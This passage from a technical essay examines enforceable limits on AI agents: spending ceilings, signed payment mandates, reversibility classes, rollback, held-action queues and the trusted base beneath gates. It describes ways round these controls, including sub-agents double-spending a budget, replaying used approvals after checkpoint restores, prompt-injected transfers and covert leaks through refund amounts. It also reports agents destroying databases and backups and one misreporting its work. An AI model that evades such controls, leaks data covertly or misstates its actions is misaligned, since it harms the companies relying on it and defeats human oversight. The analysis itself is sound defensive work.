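*Bounded Agents* takes a different approach to budgets. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each session six ceilings, which cover the depth of delegation, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, the mixing of domains and the cost of computing. A sub-agent's ceilings can't be higher than its parent's, which is the same principle as attenuation, and it inherits the amount its parent has already used. If the parent has ceiling *B* and has used *U*, the sub-agent's figures *B′* and *U′* satisfy *B′ ≤ B* and *U′ ≥ U*, so

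*B′ − U′ ≤ B − U.*

The sub-agent therefore starts with no more of the allowance left than its parent had. Its permissions also narrow, and Muruaga proves that it can't reach any resource its parent couldn't.

The theorem compares agents along one chain and does not limit what several sub-agents can do together. Suppose an agent with a ceiling of $500 has spent $100 and starts two sub-agents, each allowed to spend the remaining $400. If the system tracks their spending separately, they can spend $800 between them without contradicting the theorem. Splitting the budget as Concordat does would prevent this. A single counter for the whole session would also prevent it if every payment went through that counter, and would let one sub-agent use money that the other didn't need.

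In one of Muruaga's tests, the system blocked a third transfer when the budget allowed two. But an attack split across two sessions got through, because the system keeps no record from one session to the next. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, injected attempts to send money succeeded 75% of the time without the system and never with it. However, Muruaga credits that result to a ban on combining certain actions, so it is not evidence that the budgets work.

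### Limits that the user signs

A sub-agent or an outside company may need proof that a spending limit came from the user. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes signed documents called mandates, which list the tools an agent may use and the permitted arguments, and can also set a quota, such as a limit on total payments. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks the signature and refuses any call the mandate does not allow.

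A signature can prove who set a limit and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show how much of the allowance remains. The proxy therefore needs a separate record of spending, and anyone who can reset that record can restore the allowance. Racioppi leaves open how quotas should work when an agent passes its mandate to other agents. If the proxy compared each new mandate only with the original, an agent with a $1,000 quota could create three sub-agents with $1,000 each. Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results.

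Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates for shopping. According to AP2's *An Invitation to Collaborate*, the first version supported card-style payments with the user present. Version 0.2 also covers purchases made while the user is away. In an example from *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 signs an "open" mandate with these conditions. When tickets go on sale, the agent signs a "closed" mandate for the exact purchase. The merchant checks the items against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Both must run these checks in deterministic code, even if they use language models elsewhere.

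AP2's budget rule is the same as the cap described above. The new amount plus all earlier amounts must not exceed the maximum, and the checker then adds the new amount to the total. This works only if the checker keeps an accurate total for each mandate. If two payment companies kept separate totals for the same mandate, the agent could spend the full budget with each.

The protocol also tries to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids the shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that relies on the agent's compliance is not a hard invariant. The payment company has to record each use of a mandate and refuse a second use itself.

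Some of the details are easy to get wrong. The limit on a single payment has an optional minimum, and without one, that limit doesn't exclude negative amounts. The specification defines the limit in whole cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Another example correctly uses 20000 to set a $200 limit for a $199 pair of shoes. Software that read this number as dollars would allow $20,000. AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, are still developing the specification.

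### Spending rules on a blockchain

Some cryptocurrency wallets are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and send money. Such a program can limit the size of each transfer, cap the total or impose a delay. The computers that maintain the blockchain all enforce the same rules, so an agent can't change them through one company's server. They also process the contract's transactions in order, which prevents two payments from using the same allowance.

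Mao and colleagues describe these limits as resistant to tampering but inflexible, because changing one requires another blockchain transaction, with its own fee and delay. Marino and Juels explain that nobody can reverse a completed transfer and that, in most cases, nobody can alter a contract's code. The limit therefore has to be right before the agent makes its first payment.

The contract controls only the money it holds. An agent that also has the key to an ordinary wallet, or a key that can change the contract's settings, can spend more than the cap. Mao and colleagues recommend keeping such keys away from the model. They also say that ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents, includes spending limits, but Marino and Juels describe it as a trust layer, so adopting it may not cap an agent's spending.

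### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock exchanges dealt with fast software traders long before language models could use tools. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The rule requires these brokers to have automatic checks that reject any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The checks must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. Each firm sets its own exact limits.

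On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still had an old function, which the new system switched on by accident. That function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the number of shares a customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, so the old function did not stop. In about 45 minutes, it made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

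The account that collected Knight's unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any program that could block orders. Other checks examined orders before they reached the faulty router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If someone had stopped the software after five minutes, Knight might still have lost around $50 million. A limit for a fast agent therefore has to block payments automatically, at the last point before the money leaves.

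### Harm that has no unit

A cap limits only what it counts. A $5,000 cap on refunds does not restrict the agent's emails, and a limit of 20 emails a day does not stop the first one from containing the whole customer list. Money is easy to cap because losses add up, so two losses of $50 are as bad as one of $100, but disclosures don't add up like this. Leaking a password a second time may do little further damage, while two facts that are harmless on their own may together identify a patient. Giving an attacker administrator rights takes only one action, but may let the attacker do anything. There is also no agreed unit for damage to a company's reputation.

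Muruaga tries to create a common unit by giving each resource a score from 0 to 1. The score combines how many people or systems an action could affect, how hard it would be to reverse, and how sensitive the data is:

*score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.*

By this formula, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72, an external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88. A gate can add up these scores and limit the total as strictly as it would limit a total in dollars.

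The weights are a choice, however, and other reasonable weights give a different order. If sensitivity counted for 0.6 and the other two factors for 0.2 each, the customer record would score 0.86 and the email 0.64. The same ceiling would then permit more emails and less access to customer records, although the potential harm from each would not have changed.

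## Undoing what an agent has done

A company does not have to foresee or quantify a harm that it can reverse. Permissions, types, policies and caps prevent mistakes that someone anticipated. But if software can restore the customer database to its state at nine this morning, it hardly matters whether a hostile email, a faulty program or a mistyped file path did the damage.

"The company can always get back to the state before the agent's last action" would be a very useful hard invariant. It can hold for an edit to a private file with a saved copy, but not for an email, because no software can make the recipient forget what they have read. Even where it holds, someone has to notice the mistake while the saved copy still exists.

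### Restoration, compensation and deleted posts

People use "undo" for different results. If an agent overwrites a customer's address and software writes the old one back before anyone uses the new one, that is exact restoration. If the agent refunds $60 by mistake and the customer agrees to pay it back, the company has compensated for the error. It has its money again, but it may have paid fees, and the customer has gone to some trouble. If the agent posts the customer's phone number on a public forum and then deletes the post, it has removed only the visible trace, because anyone who read the post still has the number.

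Databases can restore earlier data exactly by using transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. To move $50 between two accounts, a program subtracts the money from one and adds it to the other. If the program crashes between these steps, the database discards the subtraction. This is safe because the database normally hides the changes from other programs until it commits them, or makes them final. Agents often can't use this protection. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that lets agents update a SQLite database. The tool commits each update before it returns a result, so a later rollback command has nothing to cancel.

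A task that takes hours does not fit in one transaction, because other programs may have to wait for the records it is using. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for such tasks. A saga divides the task into short transactions *T₁, …, Tₙ*, and its designer supplies a compensating transaction *Cᵢ* for each step except the last. The system then carries out either the whole task,

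*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,*

or some of its steps followed by their compensations in reverse order,

*T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.*

For example, an agent might book a flight and a hotel and then find no rental car. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. Other people can see each booking in the meantime, and the traveller may still owe a cancellation fee. The saga also works only if every compensating action eventually succeeds. No gate can enforce an "eventually" rule, so the software can only keep retrying and alert a person if that fails.

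Systems that recover from crashes by returning to an earlier state face the output commit problem. If a cash machine restores its memory to a checkpoint from before a withdrawal, it can't retrieve the banknotes it dispensed, and its records no longer match what happened. The machine must therefore hold the money until it has saved enough information to ensure that no recovery will erase its record of the withdrawal. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that agents have the same problem, because restoring an agent's earlier state does not reverse what it has done to outside services.

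### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose that a gate look up how reversible a tool call is before the agent makes it. They define five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Viewing changes in Git, a program that records versions of files | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact prior state | Committing a change in Git | Act, then notify |
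| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending content to outsiders | Never act without approval |

An agent's change can be undone exactly only if three conditions are met. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, through a version history or a copy made beforehand. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

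A call's class can depend on its arguments and its context. A company can lower a file edit to R1 by saving a copy of the file first, but if the copy fails, the edit returns to its original class. No backup can lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier checks only that someone has declared and confirmed the copy. Other software has to create the copy and check that it is complete.

A tool's name can be misleading because the same action can be reversible in one setting and apparently final in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a richer editor.

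Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It lists 333 tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, 115 (57%) are listed as irreversible and only 31 (15%) as exactly restorable. The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with help from AI.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 (50.7%) got the same class as in the registry, 67 got a higher class and 6 a lower one. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry called restorable, but Sufi gave only two tools in the sample that rating. Much of the disagreement concerned assumptions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure and who can carry out the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the match rate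 does not measure accuracy. The disagreement does suggest that a "restorable" label means little until someone has written down the conditions and tested them.

### Replaying recorded attacks

The researchers applied a gate based on these classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and τ²-bench. They did not rerun the agent, but counted the calls for which the gate would have requested a person's approval. Attacks had succeeded in 47 of the runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the success to a particular action. The gate would have requested approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have done so in 18.

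All 11 extra cases depend on how the gate treats web visits. Once the agent has read any data, the gate classes a web request as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. This is reasonable because a web address can carry data out, as the *ping* command did in Claude Code. But when the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, the gate also caught only 18 cases.

The gate would have made 1,904 requests for approval in 1,209 runs without an attack, or about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 requests for the simpler rule. The agent had originally completed its task in 770 of these runs, and the gate would have interrupted all but 119 of them. A request stops an attack only if the person refuses it. Claude Code users approve the great majority of such requests, so many of the 29 attacks might still have gone ahead.

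In another version, the software saved a copy of a private file before certain additions to it, and the gate then allowed those additions without requesting approval. This removed 15 requests, 14 of them in attacked runs. All 15 files could be restored exactly in simulation, but someone would first have to know that something had gone wrong, and the company would have lost 14 chances to discover an attack.

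### Rollback that erases a colleague's work

A successful undo has to remove the agent's mistake and keep what other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file that a colleague edits after the agent does. They compared three ways to recover:

| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
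| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's | Left the file alone |

Each result was the same in all four variants of the file. Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

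The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and dropping the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the row. The database matched its original state, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have reported a perfect recovery. In Git, the usual command for undoing the agent's commit moves the branch back by one commit. A colleague had since added another commit, so the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

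A conditional update is safer because it writes the old value back only if the record still contains the value the agent wrote. In the tests, this reversed the agent's change when a colleague had edited a different row and did nothing when the colleague had edited the same row. These tests made one change at a time. In a busy database, a colleague might edit the record after the software checks the value but before it restores the old one, so the software has to do both in one indivisible step, as it does with the refund record.

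### Why a better model cannot make an action reversible

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study users who change their minds while an agent is working. They divide actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. For a task *T* with the set of available tools *A*, the reversibility ratio is

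*ρ(T) = (number of tools in A that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (number of tools in A).*

Suppose an agent has five tools for reading, one for creating files that it can later delete, one for booking tickets with a cancellation fee, and one for sending email. The agent's ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

The researchers prove that if an action has no exact inverse and conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planning method can avoid having to compensate for it. They also prove that if the action is irreversible, no method can fully satisfy those wishes. Both results follow directly from the definitions. In practice, a more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend an email, so the company has to change the tools or leave the irreversible steps until last.

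The ratio is a weak guide to risk because it counts tools instead of calls. Adding ten more read-only tools would raise it from 0.75 to 0.89 without changing what the agent can damage. Zhai and colleagues also state that a run of *n* steps will on average include at least *(1 − ρ) × n* actions with unavoidable costs. That holds only if the agent uses the tools with such costs in proportion to their share of the list, and an agent with an email tool may never send an email.

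The classification also depends on what counts as making amends. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi class any message meant for outsiders as irreversible. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained a patient's diagnosis.

When a user revises a task, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact inverse, then returns to the point just before it. If a traveller changes the destination after the agent has researched hotels and booked a flight, the agent keeps its earlier work, cancels the flight and plans again. The researchers tested this in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated travel, event and publishing tasks. The results were about as good as those from starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many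 steps.

### Checkpoints in AgentRewind and STRATUS

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains both the text the model has received so far and the files in its workspace, because restoring only one would leave the model's record of its edits inconsistent with the files. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the text and files and adds the note.

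The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. Each task had a hidden list of requirements, and after each submission the agent learned only the first one it had failed. When the agent carried on after a failure, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini 33.7%. With both models, AgentRewind reached a higher final success rate than carrying on, starting again with notes from earlier attempts, or having a second model reject unsafe actions. With GPT-5.4, the second model made results markedly worse.

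These tests measured how much work was completed, not whether harm was prevented. The agent decides when to go back, so an agent that follows a hostile instruction may never do so. AgentRewind restores only the workspace files, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot reverse network requests or calls to outside services.

STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, gives the agent that made a change less say in whether to undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS carries out each repair as a transaction of limited length and keeps executed actions on a stack. A severity score determines whether the repair stands. If it does not, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the most recent, because a later action may depend on an earlier one. For example, if an agent created a server and then sent customers' traffic to it, deleting the server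 first would cut those customers off.

Chen et al. (2025) report that their system, STRATUS, resolved at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Its safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, can protect only what the severity score covers. If the score measured only alerts and response times, a repair that deleted old customer records could still pass.

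Few studies measure how well agents recover. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers mostly describe rollback mechanisms without testing them, and that the field has no agreed definition of a recovered agent. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery separately from skill at the task, but only in simulated environments. It warns that a good score on single faults does not guarantee recovery from several connected faults.

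### Payments that happen twice

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can itself cause harm. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent sends the money again.

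Banks usually catch such repeats because an ordinary program sends the same reference number when it retries. But a language model generates a new one, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000. Removing the model's deliberate randomness would not reliably solve this, since small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

In an experiment with Claude Code, a Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restored checkpoint did. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensured each outside action happened exactly once.

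Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent uses the approval to do so. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the deletion and tells it to delete another customer's data. The agent still has the approval and no record of having used it. This attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only the signature on the approval, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

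Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible call in a log kept outside the agent. After the agent is restored, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If a new call had the same purpose as a logged one, the agent would receive the old result without repeating the action. If not, the software would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers have not tested this design, and it would not provide a hard invariant because the second model could misjudge a call or be misled. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) mentions another system, Crab, that also returns stored responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

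For the refund rule, ordinary software can solve the problem by computing the reference number from the order number, so that every refund request for order 4417 has the same reference whatever the model writes. The `refunded` attribute in the Cedar policy also stops a second refund, because restoring the agent does not change the shop's records. But if an administrator restored the shop's whole database to yesterday's backup, today's refund records and spending totals would disappear, and the agent could pay the same customers again. A rollback must therefore preserve the records of what has left the company.

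### Backups that the agent can delete

On July 28, 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal project, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent was repairing the database's structure and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which can use a disposable "shadow" database that the software empties and rebuilds from saved instructions. The agent gave it the live database's address instead, and the software dropped all 22 tables.

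*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the saved instructions were out of date, so the tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared altogether. Backups restored only part of the data, but the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources. Both accounts are based on the developer's Reddit post.

The word *diff* suggests a harmless comparison, so a gate that judged commands by name would probably have allowed it. A separate credential for the test database would have been more reliable, because the agent then could not have reached the live one.

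Backups are of little use if the agent's credentials can delete them. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the token that deleted PocketOS's live data also deleted its backups. In another case, Claude Code ran a command in Terraform, a program for managing cloud infrastructure, and deleted two and a half years of homework and projects from a course platform. *Claude Code wiped entire production database* quotes the owner's post: "Automated snapshots were gone too." A company can prevent this by giving the agent a credential that can create backups but not delete or overwrite them, and keeping those permissions in a separate account.

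An attempt to undo something can also do more damage than the original mistake. In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. The agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to delete it, but deleted the developer's whole profile folder instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, which relies on a Reddit post. Undo commands therefore need to pass through the gate like any other action.

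Recovery also can't safely rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Fortune (2025) quotes a user of the coding tool Replit who believed the agent when it told him it had deleted his database, and later found that it was wrong. Software outside the model should record each action as it happens.

### Holding effects until someone checks them

Much of this trouble disappears if nothing leaves the system until a check has approved it. The agent works on drafts and copies, and the gate places each outside effect in a queue instead of carrying it out:

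1. The agent edits a copy of the files or data and writes its emails and payments as drafts.
2. Software or a person checks the drafts together.
3. A program that the agent cannot control confirms that the original records have not changed in the meantime.
4. That program releases the approved effects and discards the rest.

Discarding a draft restores the original state exactly. That state is still there, nobody outside has seen the change, and no one else has to help. Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that hold actions back in this way, and some agent systems now do something similar. According to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), one of them, Atomix, uses adapters to complete the effects of tool calls as transactions.

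Checking drafts together can reveal mistakes that no single draft shows. If the customer-service agent usually issues 40 refunds a day and the queue contains 300, the shop can stop them all before any money leaves. While it works, the agent must have no way to affect anything outside except through the queue. Even a web request meant only to read a page can disclose data, so it has to wait in the queue or go to an approved address.

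"No email is sent until ten minutes after the agent wrote it, and none is sent after someone cancels it" can be a hard invariant, because the gate needs only a clock and a list of cancelled drafts. "No harmful email is sent" still depends on whether the check detects the harm.

The delay has drawbacks. At 60 refunds an hour, a two-hour hold keeps about 120 customers waiting at any time. The gate also has to count held refunds against the spending cap, or the agent could fill the queue with more than the cap allows. If a task includes five exchanges with an outside company and each message waits ten minutes, the task takes at least 50 minutes longer.

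Holding an action also fails when a task needs a real response before it can continue, as Ligatti and colleagues noted. If an agent assumes that a held hotel booking will succeed and the hotel is full by the time the gate releases the request, all the agent's later plans may be wrong. Other actions, such as sending a warning about a failing server, lose their value while they wait.

It therefore makes sense to hold only the effects that the company could not restore or cheaply compensate for. Refusing those effects can hurt task performance much more than holding them. Kang and colleagues tested a gate, POLAR, that blocks a call unless it finds a good enough way to reverse the call. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service task, the gate improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations. It helped some weaker models with airline bookings, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score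 from 0.291 to 0.473. But on retail tasks, it reduced the score of the stronger gpt-oss-120B from 0.455 to 0.213. The score does not measure how much harm the gate prevented, so some of the loss may be worth accepting. A queue would let those retail tasks finish late, if someone is available to check the queue.

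## What the checks themselves rest on

The checks depend on programs, including the queue that holds refunds until someone approves them, the gateway that checks AgentCap's tokens, the Scala compiler that TACIT relies on, and the database that keeps a spending total. These programs run on an operating system, which runs on a processor. A fault at any level can let a forbidden refund through, even if the rule is right.

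### One refund, layer by layer

Suppose the support agent proposes a $60 refund on order 4417 and attaches a permission that the shop's software signed when the customer complained. The operating system passes the proposal to the gate. The gate checks the signature, looks up the price and the refund record, and compares the numbers. The processor executes the instructions for all of this. The shop relies on a different assumption at each layer:

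| Layer | Its job | What the shop assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Compares the request with the price and the refund record | The code gives the right answer for every possible request, including malformed ones |
| Operating system | Keeps the agent out of the gate's memory and blocks other routes to the payment service | No sequence of requests to the system gets around this separation |
| Processor | Runs the code and enforces the separation of memory | The chip does what its manual describes, and the manual covers everything that matters |
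| Signature check | Shows that the shop's software issued the permission | Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature |
| People | Write the rule, maintain the data and approve exceptions | They make no harmful change and read what they approve |

The invariant can fail only if at least one assumption is false. If assumption *i* is false with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of failure is therefore at most *p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅*. If a shop's gate has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, perfecting the signature check does little to reduce the overall risk.

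The agent may also look for such faults itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base, so the gate must handle any input the model sends.

### Anderson's three conditions

In 1972, James Anderson wrote a planning study on computer security for the US Air Force. It described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

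1. The system always invokes it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The first two match two of the four tests for a law-like constraint: complete mediation and an agent that cannot alter the rule. The third is about evidence, because the owner of a large gate would have no good way of knowing whether it was correct.

Bhattarai and Vu model their gate on Anderson's reference monitor. They state a theorem that no sequence of model outputs can make the gate carry out a denied action if the gate is implemented correctly and every action passes through it. The theorem follows almost immediately from those two conditions, so nearly all the difficulty is in showing that a real gate meets them.

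*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the monitor to be split across several enforcement points, such as a tool gateway and a network proxy, if together they cover every relevant action. Each one also adds code to the trusted base. The comparison in the refund rule might take a few hundred lines, but the Linux kernel beneath it has tens of millions, far too many to meet Anderson's third condition.

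### What the seL4 proof covers

A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls memory and processor time for all other programs. seL4 is a small kernel that grants access through capabilities. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code implement a formal specification. In outline, they showed that

*behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).*

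The kernel therefore never does anything that the specification rules out, whatever the programs above it request. The proof also excludes whole classes of common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The proof checker Isabelle verified each step. Testing had found 16 faults in the code before the proof began, and work on the proof uncovered another 144.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. For one type of processor, later work compared the compiled program with the C code, which removed the need to assume the compiler was correct. Devices that can write directly to memory still need separate control, because they could otherwise bypass the kernel.

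Secrecy needed a separate proof because a program can do only what its specification permits and still leak a secret. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a program that always prints its secret. In 2013, the seL4 researchers proved that a suitably configured kernel also prevents information from flowing between programs it is supposed to keep apart. The proof covers flows through memory and other stored state, but not through timing.

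If the shop ran its gate on seL4, it would have strong evidence that the agent could not alter the gate's memory, but no evidence that the gate compared the right numbers, because the kernel treats the gate like any other program.

### Spectre and the confinement problem

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a group of processor weaknesses called Spectre. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can change how long later operations take. A program can sometimes use these timing differences to learn about data it has no permission to read.

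The seL4 theorems rest on a model of the processor that describes the result of each instruction but not its duration. They never applied to timing leaks, so Spectre did not contradict them. The proof checker could not have detected this omission, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the model.

Butler Lampson had described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure the program does not pass it on. Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which the program could leak the data. It can write the data to storage that others can read. It can hide the data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the customer's bill. It can also use a covert channel, which nobody designed for communication, such as its effect on how busy the computer is.

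The refund tool is a channel of the second kind. Suppose an agent has read a secret and may refund any amount up to $60 in whole cents. It can choose from 6,000 amounts, so one refund can carry at most log₂ 6,000, or about 12.5, bits. Leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 11 refunds. If the shop's software sets the amount and the agent decides only whether to pay, each refund carries at most one bit, apart from what its timing reveals. Lampson similarly recommended that the customer determine everything the confined program feeds into its channels, and that the system enforce this.

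Closing every covert channel is usually impractical, because programs that share a machine affect each other's speed in many ways. Running the agent and the gate on separate computers removes most of these effects. The gate's response time can still leak information, but a fixed delay can hide most of it.

### Why signatures come closest to physical law

In a digital signature scheme, the shop's software signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The standard definition of security assumes an attacker who knows the public key and can obtain signatures on messages of their choice. The scheme is unforgeable if such an attacker, with any realistic amount of computing, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message.

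The difficulty of forging a digital signature is probably the closest thing software has to a physical law. An administrator who can grant a program more access still can't make a forged signature easy to compute. This limit applies to every computer, and it makes AgentCap's tokens and AP2's mandates hard to fake.

Unlike friction, the security of signatures rests on a conjecture. Security proofs for signatures typically show that anyone who could forge one could also solve some mathematical problem with a similar amount of work. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. A proof that even one signature scheme is unforgeable in this sense would also prove that P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of complexity theory. A proof of P ≠ NP alone would not be enough to show that a scheme is unforgeable.

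Whether a signature is safe from forgery also depends on how much the forgery would cost. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) discusses researchers who forged signatures for 1024-bit RSA, an old key size, using 1,380 years of processor time over five months. The method works only on signatures without the usual padding, so it does not threaten ordinary uses of RSA. At one cent per processor-hour, the work would cost about $120,000. That price might deter an attacker if the key protects $60 refunds, but not if it protects a bank's transfers.

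### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed", so replacing a faulty program would not remove them.

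The companies reported the findings to the US government. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first planned.

They did not name any affected algorithm or say whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or both. They also did not say how much an attack would cost or whether anyone has carried one out. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. A shop that relies on signed permissions therefore cannot tell from the statement whether its signatures are affected.

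US agencies have revealed little more. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote them as finding no "immediate and widespread threat", which doesn't rule out an attack that only a few wealthy organisations could afford. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum algorithms and wants cryptographers to reassess its projections for the older ones. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to refer to research Anthropic had already published, not to the private findings.

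### What outsiders infer

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that the weakness probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites and security chips use for signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) asked organisations to look for these curves but did not flag RSA. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) adds that the agency still tolerates 2048-bit RSA in old systems, although experts had considered the curve P-256 stronger. Garrett also gives an innocent explanation, that the NSA may not know of any old system that needs P-256.

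The browser makers' reactions fit Valsorda's reading. On March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). A certificate authority signs statements linking a website to its key, and a browser or gate follows a chain of these signatures to decide whether it has reached the real payment service. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted about one in four unexpired web certificates under an affected authority. Most of these will expire before the deadline, so the change may go smoothly. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show how weak the curves are.

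A careful organization can add a newer signature algorithm, but this helps only once its gate stops accepting the old one, because an attacker will forge whichever kind of signature is easiest to forge. Valsorda makes the same point about certificates, which are secure only when no vulnerable authority is still trusted.

Hardware slows the change because, as Garrett notes, most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. Such a chip keeps a secret key where software cannot copy it. Garrett estimates that physically extracting the key costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in the chip may still be safer than a strong key on a disk. Nobody outside the small group that knows the findings can make this comparison.

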